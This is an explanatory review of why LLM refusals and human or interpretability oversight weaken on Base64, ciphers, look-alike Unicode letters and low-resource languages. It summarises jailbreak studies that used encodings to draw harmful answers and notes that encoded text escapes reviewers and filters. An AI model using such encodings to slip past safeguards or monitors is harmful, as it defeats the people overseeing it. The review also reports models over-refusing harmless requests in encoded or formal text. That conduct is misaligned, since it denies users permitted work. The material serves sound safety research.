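# Mismatched generalization: why safety training and human oversight both weaken on encoded text, rare languages and specialist subjects

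## What safety training and human reviewers each cover

Mismatched generalization is a failure of safety training in which a large language model can carry out requests in an unusual form, such as a cipher or a rare language, but its training to refuse harmful requests does not extend to that form. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced the term to explain why certain tricks for getting around a model's refusals work.

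Unusual text is also hard for people to check. A reviewer (here, anyone who inspects a model's outputs or internal workings for safety) cannot judge an answer in Amharic without knowing Amharic, and may not notice that a string of letters and digits contains a sentence. Reviewers may or may not miss the same inputs that safety training does not cover. The overlap matters because a developer can fix a failure that someone has seen.

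### Pretraining and safety training

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. This text includes source code, chemistry papers, forum arguments in dozens of languages and a good deal of machine-generated clutter, and the model picks up whatever skills help it predict all of that, without anyone choosing them. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. The developer trains it on example conversations, then usually on pairs of better and worse answers, and often with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass some check. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

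The difference in scale is easiest to see in Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers published all of their training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining. The developers trained the smaller of their two reasoning models on example conversations that used 2,268,468 prompts, of which 89,642, or about 4%, came from three safety collections. The stage that compares answers used 200,000 prompts, including another 11,881 safety prompts. The reinforcement learning stage covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety category.

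A little post-training can be enough partly because it mostly draws out abilities the model already has, an idea called the superficial alignment hypothesis. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested this hypothesis in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* by measuring how much extra information a pretrained model needs to do a task well. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough, about the size of one photograph. They studied mathematics, translation and instruction following, so the result applies to refusal only by analogy. But it suggests that a model can follow unusual kinds of text that its safety training doesn't cover because that ability comes from pretraining.

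Safety data is also hard to get outside English, for reasons listed in *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026). Native speakers willing to do this sensitive work are expensive and slow to recruit. Skilled red-teamers, the people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, rarely cover small languages at scale. Machine translation misses the local groups, events and slurs that make a request harmful in a particular place. Models that could translate harmful prompts often refuse to, so existing safety training makes new safety data harder to produce.

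Language coverage can shrink between training and safety testing even when developers care about small languages. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe a Swiss model family that they pretrained on text in 1,811 languages, with 149 languages included in post-training. The multilingual safety benchmark they ran covers 12. They acknowledge that this falls short of the languages in their training data and describe most safety work as almost exclusively English.

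Wei and colleagues attribute mismatched generalization to this difference in breadth. They distinguish it from competing objectives, where a model's training to be helpful conflicts with its training to be safe, as when a user demands that every answer begin with an enthusiastic yes. Mismatched generalization does not require such a conflict. The pretraining text covers the kind of input involved but the safety data does not, so the model responds as it would to any other instruction. They offered this as a hypothesis about why attacks work and supported it by using it to build new attacks, including Base64 requests that got past GPT-4 and Claude v1.3.

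The reach of safety training has to be tested, because a list of the languages in the data doesn't reliably show it. Training on English refusals carries over to other languages to some degree, but how much varies widely by model. Neuwinger and colleagues gave several open models 200 harmful requests in English and in translated versions. Olmo 3.1 32B complied with none of the English requests and 13.7% of the translated ones. Llama 3.3 70B's compliance rate fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% in translation, and Qwen3.5 27B's stayed at or below 0.5% throughout. The translated versions also used different harmful details, so language was not the only thing that changed. Even so, the Llama result is not what one would expect from the idea that safety training is mainly English.

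### Encoded text and low-resource languages

Encoded text is text rewritten by a fixed rule. Base64 is the most common example in this research. Programmers use it to send images and other files through channels that accept only plain text, such as email. It is also common on the web, which is presumably how language models learn it. The standard, *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006), sets out the rule, which turns each group of three bytes into four printable characters.

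Take the word "cat". Computers store its letters as the numbers 99, 97 and 116, which in binary, with eight digits each, are

`01100011 01100001 01110100`

Base64 keeps the same 24 digits in the same order and cuts them into groups of six:

`011000 110110 000101 110100`

In decimal, these groups are 24, 54, 5 and 52. The standard numbers its 64 characters from 0, starting with the capital letters, followed by the small letters, the ten digits, and the signs + and /. Number 24 is Y, 54 is the digit 2, 5 is F and 52 is the digit 0, so "cat" becomes `Y2F0`. If the text's length is not a multiple of three bytes, the encoder fills the last group with zeros and adds one or two equals signs at the end.

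Because the rule works on groups of three, a word's encoded form depends on where the word falls. The phrase "a cat" becomes `YSBjYXQ=`, which doesn't contain `Y2F0`, the code for "cat". A person who had memorised that code would miss the word here, and so would a filter that searches for particular words. Josefsson warns that the encoding hides information from view but provides no real confidentiality, since anyone with a decoder can reverse it instantly.

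A cipher replaces characters according to a rule, with or without a secret key. In ROT13, an old internet convention for hiding the endings of films, each letter moves thirteen places along the alphabet, so "cat" becomes "png". There is plenty of text about ROT13 online. But a cipher invented on the spot appears in no training data, so a model can follow it only if the user explains the rule, further training teaches it, or the model works it out.

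In this report, a low-resource language is one with little text available for training and few tools or specialists for checking models. Researchers do not agree on what the term means. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a close reading of 150 language-technology papers, found that the label can refer to a lack of data, speakers, linguists, money or digital devices. These shortages do not always occur together. Quechua, in South America, has millions of speakers but lacks the materials for good language software. Cherokee has around 2,000 speakers and Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, has about 50,000, but the language catalogue Ethnologue rates Cherokee higher for digital support.

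### Looking inside a model

Reviewers can read what a model writes and can also try to read what it computes. As a model processes a text, it represents each token as long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through successive layers of arithmetic. The smaller Apertus model from Hernández-Cano and colleagues, for example, uses a list of 4,096 numbers for each token at each layer.

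A single number in such a list rarely has a clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron, the unit that produces one of these numbers, which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A direction, which is a fixed combination of many numbers, is more likely to have a clear meaning. A list of 4,096 numbers can be pictured as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction is an arrow in that space, and adding "French" to a sentence might move the point along one such arrow. A feature is a direction that responds to a particular kind of content.

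To find features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

Here x is the activation, b is a constant list of numbers (the bias), each d is the direction of one feature and each f(x) is how strongly that feature is active. The network computes each strength as a weighted sum of the numbers in x, plus a constant, and replaces negative results with zero. Training rewards accurate reproduction of x and penalises large total strength, which pushes most of the strengths to zero. For a sentence about football in French, the sum might be the bias plus 4 times a "French" direction plus 2.5 times a "football" direction, with thousands of other features at zero. Bricken and colleagues used this method to extract 4,096 features from a 512-neuron part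 of a small model, and some of those features respond to Base64.

Dictionary features come without labels. A person or, more often nowadays, another language model has to read the texts that activate each feature most and write a short label for it. This method therefore still depends on understanding the text, but moves that work to the labeling step.

Researchers can also compute a direction for a concept they choose in advance. For the harmfulness direction, they average the activations over many harmful requests and subtract the average over many harmless ones. With activations of just two numbers, a harmful average of (3, 1) and a harmless average of (1, 1) give the direction (2, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number. A refusal direction makes a model refuse when researchers add it to the activations and comply when they remove it. Researchers often compute it by the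 same subtraction, so the two names may refer to the same direction.

A probe is a small classifier that detects a property from a model's activations. It typically multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. One might train it on a few thousand requests labelled "harmful" or "harmless", then use it to flag harmful ones among new requests. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) uses similar classifiers to detect harmful requests in several languages.

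The usual measure of such a detector is AUC, the chance that it scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. Suppose a probe gives two harmful requests 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones 0.6 and 0.2. The harmful request scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC measures only the ranking, so if a change of language lowered every score by the same amount, the AUC within that language would stay the same, but an alarm with a fixed threshold would start to miss harmful requests.

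### Three sets of inputs

Let C be the set of inputs that a model can handle, S the set that its safety training covers, and R the set that its reviewers can read, counting both what the model writes and what their tools show of its activations. An ordinary English request for burglary tips is in all three sets. If an input is in C but outside S, the model may give a harmful answer, though a reviewer who can read it might notice. If an input is in C but outside R, nobody can check the answer, but the model may still refuse. The worrying inputs are those in C but outside both S and R, because the model may give a harmful answer that nobody can check.

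The size of that region depends on how much the two gaps overlap, as well as on the size of each gap. Suppose, with invented figures, that S misses 10% of C and R misses 20%. If the gaps are independent, 2% of C falls in both. If reviewers can't read any of what safety training misses, the figure is 10%, and if the gaps don't overlap, it is zero.

The gaps in S and R can be expected to overlap somewhat in low-resource languages, because a shortage of text and speakers could leave developers with both few safety examples and few people to hire as reviewers. For example, Neuwinger and colleagues built safety prompts in 60 languages, but human experts checked only 11 of those languages, and language models did the rest of the judging. The gaps can also have separate causes. Quechua has many speakers, so a developer who looked for reviewers could presumably find some even where training text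 is scarce. Base64 falls outside S if developers didn't think to include it in safety training, and outside R only until someone runs a decoder. In a hazardous field such as virology, developers have strong reasons to train refusals, but few people can tell a dangerous answer from a merely technical one, so R might be small where S is fairly large.

C also shrinks in obscure domains, which helps the developer, because a model that cannot follow a language cannot do much harm in it. But a model can partly know a language. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested translation between German and Romansh, a Swiss language with about 60,000 speakers, using a score that measures overlap with a reference translation. The two Apertus models scored 27.2 and 33.7 when translating Puter, a written variety of Romansh, into German, but only 8.9 and 9.9 when translating German into Puter. Scores for different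 target languages are not strictly comparable, but the models seem to understand Puter much better than they write it. Understanding is enough for C, since a model can take a request in one language and answer in another. C also tends to grow as developers train larger models, even if nobody targets a particular language or code. S and R grow mainly when somebody pays for more safety data or more reviewers. For this reason, Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone could make mismatched generalization worse.

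## Refusal of requests written in Base64 and other encodings

In the spring of 2023, Wei and colleagues tested encoded requests on three commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. All three are long out of date, and their failure rates don't show how current models behave. The experiments still matter because later researchers adopted both their explanation and their method of sending encoded harmful requests and counting the refusals. However, the number of refusals is a poor measure of whether a model recognises harm in encoded text.

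### The 2023 experiments

Wei and colleagues started with 32 harmful requests, 16 from OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and 16 adapted from Anthropic's records of people attacking its models, so developers had already trained against requests of this kind. They sent each request in plain English and then again under about 30 attack methods, several of which used Base64. They read the answers themselves and sorted them into refusals, harmful answers on the topic, and unclear replies, such as muddled ones from a model that had not understood. They did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

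In plain English, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to one of the 32 requests and Claude v1.3 to none. When the requests were in Base64 and the models were told to answer in Base64 too, GPT-4 gave 11 harmful answers and Claude gave 12. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the least capable of the three models, gave only one, but 29 of its 32 replies were unclear because it mostly couldn't read Base64.

This fits the explanation that models learn to follow Base64 in pretraining and that safety training then includes no Base64 requests, but other results from the same experiments fit it less well. When the researchers encoded only the request and let the model answer in English, GPT-4 refused 28 of the 32 requests and Claude refused 31. So safety training did work on most Base64 requests, at least when the answer was in English. Wei and colleagues suggest that the text a model has already written affects whether it refuses,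 which would explain why encoding the answer makes a difference. They also describe the encoded request as more important than the encoded answer, but there is very little evidence for this, since GPT-4 gave three harmful answers when only the request was in Base64 and two when only the answer was.

The most effective single attack on GPT-4 combined Base64 with several other tricks, including some that exploit competing objectives. It got harmful answers to 30 of the 32 requests and to 93% of a larger set of 317. Wei and colleagues ran only their three strongest attacks on the larger set. These did not include Base64 by itself, so the 93% does not measure the effect of encoding alone.

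Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, found a similar pattern with other codes. With the most effective code for English, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers 72.1% of the time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, which understood fewer of the codes, did so 23.7% of the time. On questions about crime, however, a version of the attack in ordinary English worked about as well against GPT-4 as the code did (70.9% unsafe answers, compared with 68.3%), so the encoding cannot have been the whole cause.

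### Must a safeguard be as capable as the model?

From the Base64 results, Wei and colleagues argued for safety-capability parity, the principle that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they guard. They concluded that future models would need safeguards built from models of similar ability. Suppose a developer uses a small model to screen requests before a large one sees them. If only the large model can read Base64, the small model lets a harmful request in Base64 through, and the large model answers it. People who label outputs by hand have much the same difficulty unless they have tools to help. Larger models also pick up new codes unpredictably, so developers can't list the codes in advance.

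Their prediction about capabilities has held up well. GPT-4 gave unclear replies to most requests in ROT13, and they guessed that a successor might handle the cipher. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, tested five models on the Caesar cipher, which is like ROT13 but shifts each letter by only three places. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 99% of the harmless texts without an error. *Base64Bench*, a test of how well models encode and decode Base64, found that models available in late 2025 could mostly read it.

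The conclusion about safeguards is weaker for standard encodings than for codes that users make up. A short program can decode a standard encoding, and the screening model then needs only to understand English. In tests reported in *Trojan-Speak* (2026), Anthropic's classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers, caught every sample in plain Base64 or ROT13. For a code that a user makes up, there is no decoder to run before screening.

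A safeguard that can read encoded text as well as the model can is not sufficient, because it must also recognise a harmful request as harmful and act on that. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 could read the Base64 requests but still answered a third of them.

### The harm gap

Along with the harmful requests, Wei and colleagues sent one harmless question, whose answer was a unicorn, through every attack to check that the model could still answer. Claude v1.3 failed this question under the same Base64 attack that drew 12 harmful answers from it. One question is too few to estimate a rate, and most later work omitted even that check. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined eleven papers on attacks that rewrite the input and found that only one reported how often a model refuses harmless text after the same rewriting.

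To see why this matters, imagine a model that reads encoded requests, refuses the harmful ones and answers the rest. Imagine another that refuses anything containing odd characters. On a test made up only of harmful requests, both score 100%. A model that can't read the encoding may score nearly as well, because the grader may count a confused reply as a refusal. Zhang and colleagues distinguish these cases with the harm gap:

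harm gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

The harm gap is 1 for a model with perfect judgement and 0 for a model that refuses either everything or nothing.

They measured the gap on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The requests came from JailbreakBench, a public test set with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. For instance, a harmful request about defamation is paired with a harmless one on the same subject, so a model cannot separate the two groups by subject alone.

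The encoding in their main comparison replaces 21 Latin letters with Cyrillic letters that look the same, so a reviewer can read the text at a glance, unlike Base64. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" are indistinguishable on most screens, but computers store them as different numbers, so the model receives different tokens. Each encoded request came inside a short template that identified the encoding. Another model, GPT-5 mini, then classified each reply as a refusal or not.

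In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. The difference between these rates, the harm gap, was 0.82. With look-alike letters, it refused 99% of both, so the gap fell to 0. Qwen2.5-7B refused 92% of harmful and 11% of harmless requests in plain text, and 91% and 30% with look-alike letters, so its gap fell from 0.81 to 0.61.

| Model | Harmful refused: plain | Harmful refused: look-alike | Harmless refused: plain | Harmless refused: look-alike | Harm gap: plain | Harm gap: look-alike |
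|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | +0.82 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.30 | +0.81 | +0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.48 | +0.79 | +0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.63 | +0.37 | +0.28 |

On encoded text, Llama's refusals no longer depended on what the request asked for, while Qwen's mostly still did. A test that used only harmful requests would miss this difference and rank Llama slightly above Qwen, at 0.99 to 0.91. When requests were written in look-alike letters, Mistral started to refuse most harmless ones, and its refusals of harmful ones rose from 38% in plain text to 91%. A harmful-only test would make the encoding seem to improve safety, but Mistral's harm gap fell by 0.09, which is small enough to be chance.

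To check whether the models understood the harmless requests less well, Zhang and colleagues asked them to decode and restate the requests. Every model could read most of the look-alike text, and for three of the four, the success rates on harmful and harmless requests were within 0.02 of each other. For Tülu the rates differed by 0.10, too little to explain its gap of 0.45.

Refusing all look-alike text might be a sensible policy, since few people have an honest reason to write that way, and Zhang and colleagues take no position on it. But Llama's 0.99 isn't evidence that it recognises harm through an encoding, so it gives no reason to expect similar refusals in other unusual scripts. Zhang and colleagues also tested the bold alphabet that the Unicode character standard provides for mathematics, which Llama, Qwen and Tülu read perfectly. In that alphabet, Llama refused only 59% of the harmful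 requests, along with 41% of the harmless ones. Tülu refused 44% of the harmful requests, down from 95% in plain text. This looks much more like the mismatched generalization Wei and colleagues described, in which a model reads the text well but refuses less. Qwen kept a harm gap of 0.77, close to its plain-text level. The effect of encoding therefore depends on both the model and the encoding, and the same model can refuse too much in one script and too little in another.

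A model that does not refuse a request has not necessarily given a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues tried using an automatic judge to identify successful attacks, but it wrongly flagged 61% to 70% of the models' answers to harmless plain-text requests. They therefore reported only refusal rates.

### The template and the characters

An encoded request differs from a plain one in its characters and in having a template that announces the encoding. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues added a template-only condition, which puts the same template around a request in ordinary letters. The template's effect is the fall in the harm gap from plain text to template-only, and the characters' effect is any further fall from template-only to encoded text. The figures below come from a separate set of runs, so they differ slightly from those above.

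| Model | Plain gap | Template-only gap | Encoded gap | Lost to template | Lost to characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.83 | +0.16 | −0.01 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.82 | +0.80 | +0.55 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Tülu-3-8B | +0.80 | +0.52 | +0.43 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.36 | +0.48 | +0.27 | −0.12 | 0.21 |

Most of Llama's loss came from the template, not the changed characters. Putting the template around ordinary English raised its refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 83%, so Llama seems to have reacted mainly to the mention of an encoding. The template had little effect on Qwen, whose loss of 0.25 came from the changed characters. Tülu showed a milder version of Llama's pattern, and the effect of the changed characters on it was too small to distinguish from noise. Mistral's gap appeared to widen with the template, but that change could also be noise.

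The template-only condition doesn't fully separate the effect of the template from that of the encoding. The template describes an encoding that isn't there, so a model might refuse partly because the instruction makes no sense. Still, the difference between Llama and Qwen is large, and it suggests different repairs. Llama might need training on harmless requests that mention encodings, while Qwen might need examples written in the unusual characters. Comparing only plain and encoded requests would make both models' losses look like effects of the encoding.

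### Later stages of training

Four models from different developers differ in too many ways for one to tell which part of their training caused their results to differ. Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, allows a closer comparison because its developers released a copy after each of its three post-training stages (example conversations, then paired answers, then reinforcement learning).

In plain text, the harm gap rose from 0.55 after the first stage to 0.79 and then 0.80. Nearly all of this rise came from fewer refusals of harmless requests, which fell from 45% to 16%. The developers had included harmless examples that contrast with harmful ones to reduce unnecessary refusals. Zhang and colleagues found that the improvement carried over to look-alike text, where the gap rose from 0.20 to 0.29 and then 0.46. The encoded gap was 0.35 smaller than the plain-text gap after the first stage,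 0.50 smaller after the second and 0.34 smaller at the end, so encoded text finished about as far behind as it had been after the first stage.

The usual measure would not have shown this improvement. Refusal of harmful look-alike requests fell from 99% to 94%, a difference of five requests, which a reader might reasonably take as no change or a slight decline in safety. Meanwhile, the model had stopped refusing about 30 of the 100 harmless requests that it refused after the first stage.

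Whether training narrowed the difference depends partly on how it is measured. The encoded gap rose from 36% to 58% of the plain gap, so encoded text caught up somewhat by that measure. But the difference widened in the middle stage before shrinking in the last, and three copies of one model are too few to establish a trend. The Tülu result is still evidence against the idea that ordinary post-training has no effect outside ordinary text.

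### Larger and newer models

These results come from models that are small by current standards, and with 100 requests of each kind, differences below about 0.15 are unreliable. The main comparison rests on one encoding because most of the others failed the researchers' checks. In some cases the models often repeated the encoded text back, and the judge's instructions counted that as a refusal. The researchers set their thresholds on the same 200 requests they used for the results. They also withdrew the result of a probe meant to test whether the models still registered harm internally, and the refusal rates alone don't show whether the models did.

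None of the four models could read Base64, so the results do not test the original 2023 example. Somewhat larger models can read it. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters received 150 harmful requests in Base64, and about 21% and 18% of their answers, respectively, scored above a set threshold for harmfulness. Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model from the same family could not read such requests. This fits Wei and colleagues' claim that some failures appear only once a model is large enough, although the tests of the smaller and larger models used different requests and measures.

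In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) published the most informative test of leading commercial models, its half of an exercise in which it and Anthropic tested each other's models. OpenAI took 60 questions that its policies prohibit and rewrote each in about 20 ways, including Base64 and ROT13. Its reasoning model o3, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, resisted most of the rewritten requests. Its remaining failures were mostly on Base64-style requests, with a few on translations into low-resource languages and on combined attacks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 failed occasionally on encoded requests and more often on harmful questions rephrased as history. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, older OpenAI models that don't reason this way, were more vulnerable to simple encodings.

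Encoding was still a problem for strong models in 2025, but a much smaller one than in 2023. A more precise comparison isn't possible because OpenAI gives no separate failure rate for Base64, and its staff found many errors when they checked the automatic grader's results by hand. Both companies had also relaxed some of the safeguards around their models, so the results reflect the models' own training rather than the products people use. Every question was one a model should refuse, so the test can't show whether o3 recognised the harm or just distrusted the format.

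Maskey and colleagues come closer to answering that for an earlier generation of models. They asked models only to decode texts, not act on them, and compared harmless texts with harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of perfect decoding fell from 99% for harmless texts to 64% for harmful requests on the Caesar cipher, and from 95% to 61% on Morse code. A partial-credit score fell about as far, which suggests that the model often declined to decode rather than just making small errors. GPT-4o decoded 86% of each kind of text in Morse code. The harmless and harmful texts were not matched by topic or length, and the researchers inferred refusals from lost accuracy. Still, Claude seems to have read the cipher and recognised at least some of the harm, because a reaction to the format alone would probably have lowered its accuracy on harmless texts too.

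*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that some frontier models still answered harmful requests in cipher, though the test used only five attempts per model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to get past their safeguards reliably, rather than by whether a single trick works. This measure is arguably closer to the real risk, because an attacker who fails with Base64 can try something else.

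Current models' refusals of unencoded text can also depend on format or hardly distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 55 of 60 attempts at harmless biology prompts and all 60 attempts at borderline ones, a difference of only about 8 percentage points. A test without the harmless prompts would have recorded a nearly perfect score. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles hidden in stories, found that Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles in a formal style but accepted some of those in prose. A content filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts, and the model did very well on the 14 it could answer.

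Filters also make refusal rates harder to interpret, because a tester who counts refusals may be counting the decisions of two systems. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates them for Claude Opus 5 on 7,664 plain-text prompts. The filter stopped 794 prompts before the model saw them, and the model refused another 790. Of the prompts the filter stopped, 517 came from sets that other researchers had labelled harmless. If a product like this had a low harm gap on encoded text, its developer would need to know which system was responsible before trying to fix it.

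## Whether models turn different languages and encodings into shared internal concepts

If a model represents a translated or encoded request in the same way as the plain English version, safety training in English might carry over to it, and so might any tool that inspects activations. Refusal rates don't show whether the representations match. Researchers have studied this question closely for widely spoken languages, but very little for encoded text.

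### The opposite of "small"

The clearest example is from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found features with a method related to sparse autoencoders, then estimated how strongly each feature affected the others and the final answer.

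In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites were active, and together they activated features for largeness. These features respond to their concept in many languages. Other features were specific to one language. For example, some responded to an opening quotation mark in French text and helped the model express largeness as "grand" instead of "big" or 大. Of the 27 features the researchers counted in the shared part of the computation, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three simplified diagrams.

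Two languages could activate the same features without the model using them, so the researchers also changed the features to see whether the answer changed. They turned down the features for opposites and turned up synonym features taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in each language. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, also taken from English, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning.

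This is good evidence that the shared features help produce the model's answers. But the synonym swap took effect only at about four times the features' normal strength, so the features probably capture only part of the mechanism. Anthropic acknowledges that its method misses much of the computation even on short prompts.

A broader test used paragraphs on many topics and their translations. For each pair of versions, the researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of features active in both by the number active in at least one. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, and the difference was especially clear for languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

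### Early, middle and late layers

These results fit a three-stage account of how models handle languages. Early layers turn the tokens of the input language into concepts, middle layers work on those concepts in a form that many languages share, and late layers turn the result into tokens of the output language. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) proposed a version of this account in *Do Llamas Work in English?* after studying Llama 2, a family of models whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese.

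They used the logit lens, a simple way to read a model's middle layers. A model normally chooses its next token after the last layer, where it multiplies the final activation h by a large table of numbers U to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = U·h

It then makes each token's probability proportional to e raised to its score. Activations have the same number of entries in every layer, so researchers can multiply a middle-layer activation by U and see which token scores highest. As an invented example, suppose a middle-layer activation is (2, 1), and U has the row (2, 0) for "flower" and (0, 3) for 花, the Chinese word for flower. The scores are 4 and 3. If these were the only two tokens, "flower" would have a probability of 73%. If later layers changed the activation to (1, 3), the scores would be 2 and 9, and 花 would have a probability above 99%.

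Llama 2 behaved similarly. When Wendler and colleagues had it translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese, the lens showed "flower" in the middle layers and 花 at the end. They repeated the test with 139 Chinese words, and with words in German, French and Russian. In the translation task, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent was readable in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English word then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it near the end.

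In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024), Wu, Yu and colleagues extended the idea to ordinary sentences, arithmetic and computer code. They took 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations and compared the activations for each sentence and its translation using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Unrelated sentences can also have similar activations, so they subtracted the average similarity of pairs that weren't translations from the average for pairs that were. The difference was largest around the middle layers in the four models they tested.

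*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (Tezuka and Inoue, 2025) later looked for the parts of the model that move text into the shared space. It scored each neuron in the first 20 layers of Llama 3 8B by how far it pushed activations towards the average position of matching sentences in English and another language. Switching off the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores, about 0.2% of the total, sharply reduced the gap in similarity between translations and unrelated sentences. Switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. A small number of neurons therefore seems to do much of the mapping, at least in this model.

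Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, tested a prediction about translation quality. If a model translates by way of shared concepts, its skill in each language separately should be enough to predict how well it translates between them. They fitted two equations:

quality = a + b·(source skill) + c·(target skill)

quality = a + b·(source skill) + c·(target skill) + d·(source skill × target skill)

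They measured skill with a multiple-choice knowledge test and translation quality by overlap with a reference translation. Across 18 languages, the first equation explained 73.9% of the variation in quality for Llama 3.1 8B, and the second explained 74.1%. Both explained 51.0% for Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, so the extra term added almost nothing. But a plain product is a narrow test of what might be special about a pair of languages, and the amount of training text in each language could drive both skill and translation quality. Brinton and colleagues also found that some of the same model components affect both translation and single-language tasks, which is more direct evidence.

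However, the middle layers do contain some information about the output language. In *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026), researchers gave Llama 3 8B a prompt to translate "I saw the green car" into French, stopping where the next word should be "voiture" (car). They then replaced the activations at one layer with those from a prompt to translate "I saw the red chair" into Dutch. Dutch puts the adjective first, so the next word there was "rode" (red). The result depended on which layer's activations they replaced.

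| Layer replaced | Next word | What came from the Dutch prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | voiture (French, "car") | Nothing |
| From layer 14 | verte (French, "green") | Word order |
| From layer 17 | groene (Dutch, "green") | Word order and language |
| From layer 19 | rode (Dutch, "red") | Word order, language and meaning |

The model can evidently determine word order and language separately from meaning, as the three-stage account requires. But it adopts the target language's word order while the logit lens still shows English words. When a model translates "red apple" into French, its middle layers represent "apple" before "red", because French puts the noun first. So the shared stage carries some of the output language's grammar as well as concepts.

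### Is the shared space English?

Some researchers think that models work mainly in English and translate at the end, and *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) argues for this view. Wendler and colleagues preferred a weaker interpretation, in which the middle layers hold concepts that lie closer to English than to other languages. The logit lens can't easily settle the matter because it can only return tokens. It would show a concept that belonged to no language as the nearest word, which is likely to be English in a model trained mostly on English.

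Wu and colleagues found that the middle layers of Baichuan 2, a mainly Chinese model, were closer to Chinese even when it was reading English. In the middle layers of BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, no language clearly dominated and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning, but translations still had similar activations. A model can therefore have a shared space that isn't centred on English and that the logit lens can't read in any language.

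A model can also mix languages internally when its input is in only one. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) applied a similar readout to an audio model, using 948 clips with English prompts. Of the leading words in the middle layers, 52.6% were English and 38.5% Chinese.

English has some special status in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the shared features for largeness act more directly on the English word than on its equivalents in other languages. A shared space is also not neutral between cultures. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained only on English with models trained on English and another language. The researchers aligned each pair of models using 3,000 common English words, then measured where 1,000 other English concepts fell on 50 scales, such as red to white. Adding a second language shifted the English concepts by more than the English-only models differed from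 one another. One would expect "wedding dress" to shift, for example, since brides wear white in some places and red in others.

### When it forms and which languages it reaches

*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model learns each language separately and merges them later. The study used 26 copies of EuroLLM 1.7B, a small European model, saved at different points in pretraining. The researchers recorded activations while the model translated a word such as "mill" between several pairs of languages, averaged them, and inserted the average while the model was translating "skirt" from Estonian into French. If the model wrote "moulin", the French for "mill", the average must have carried a meaning that the model could express in a language none of the recordings had used.

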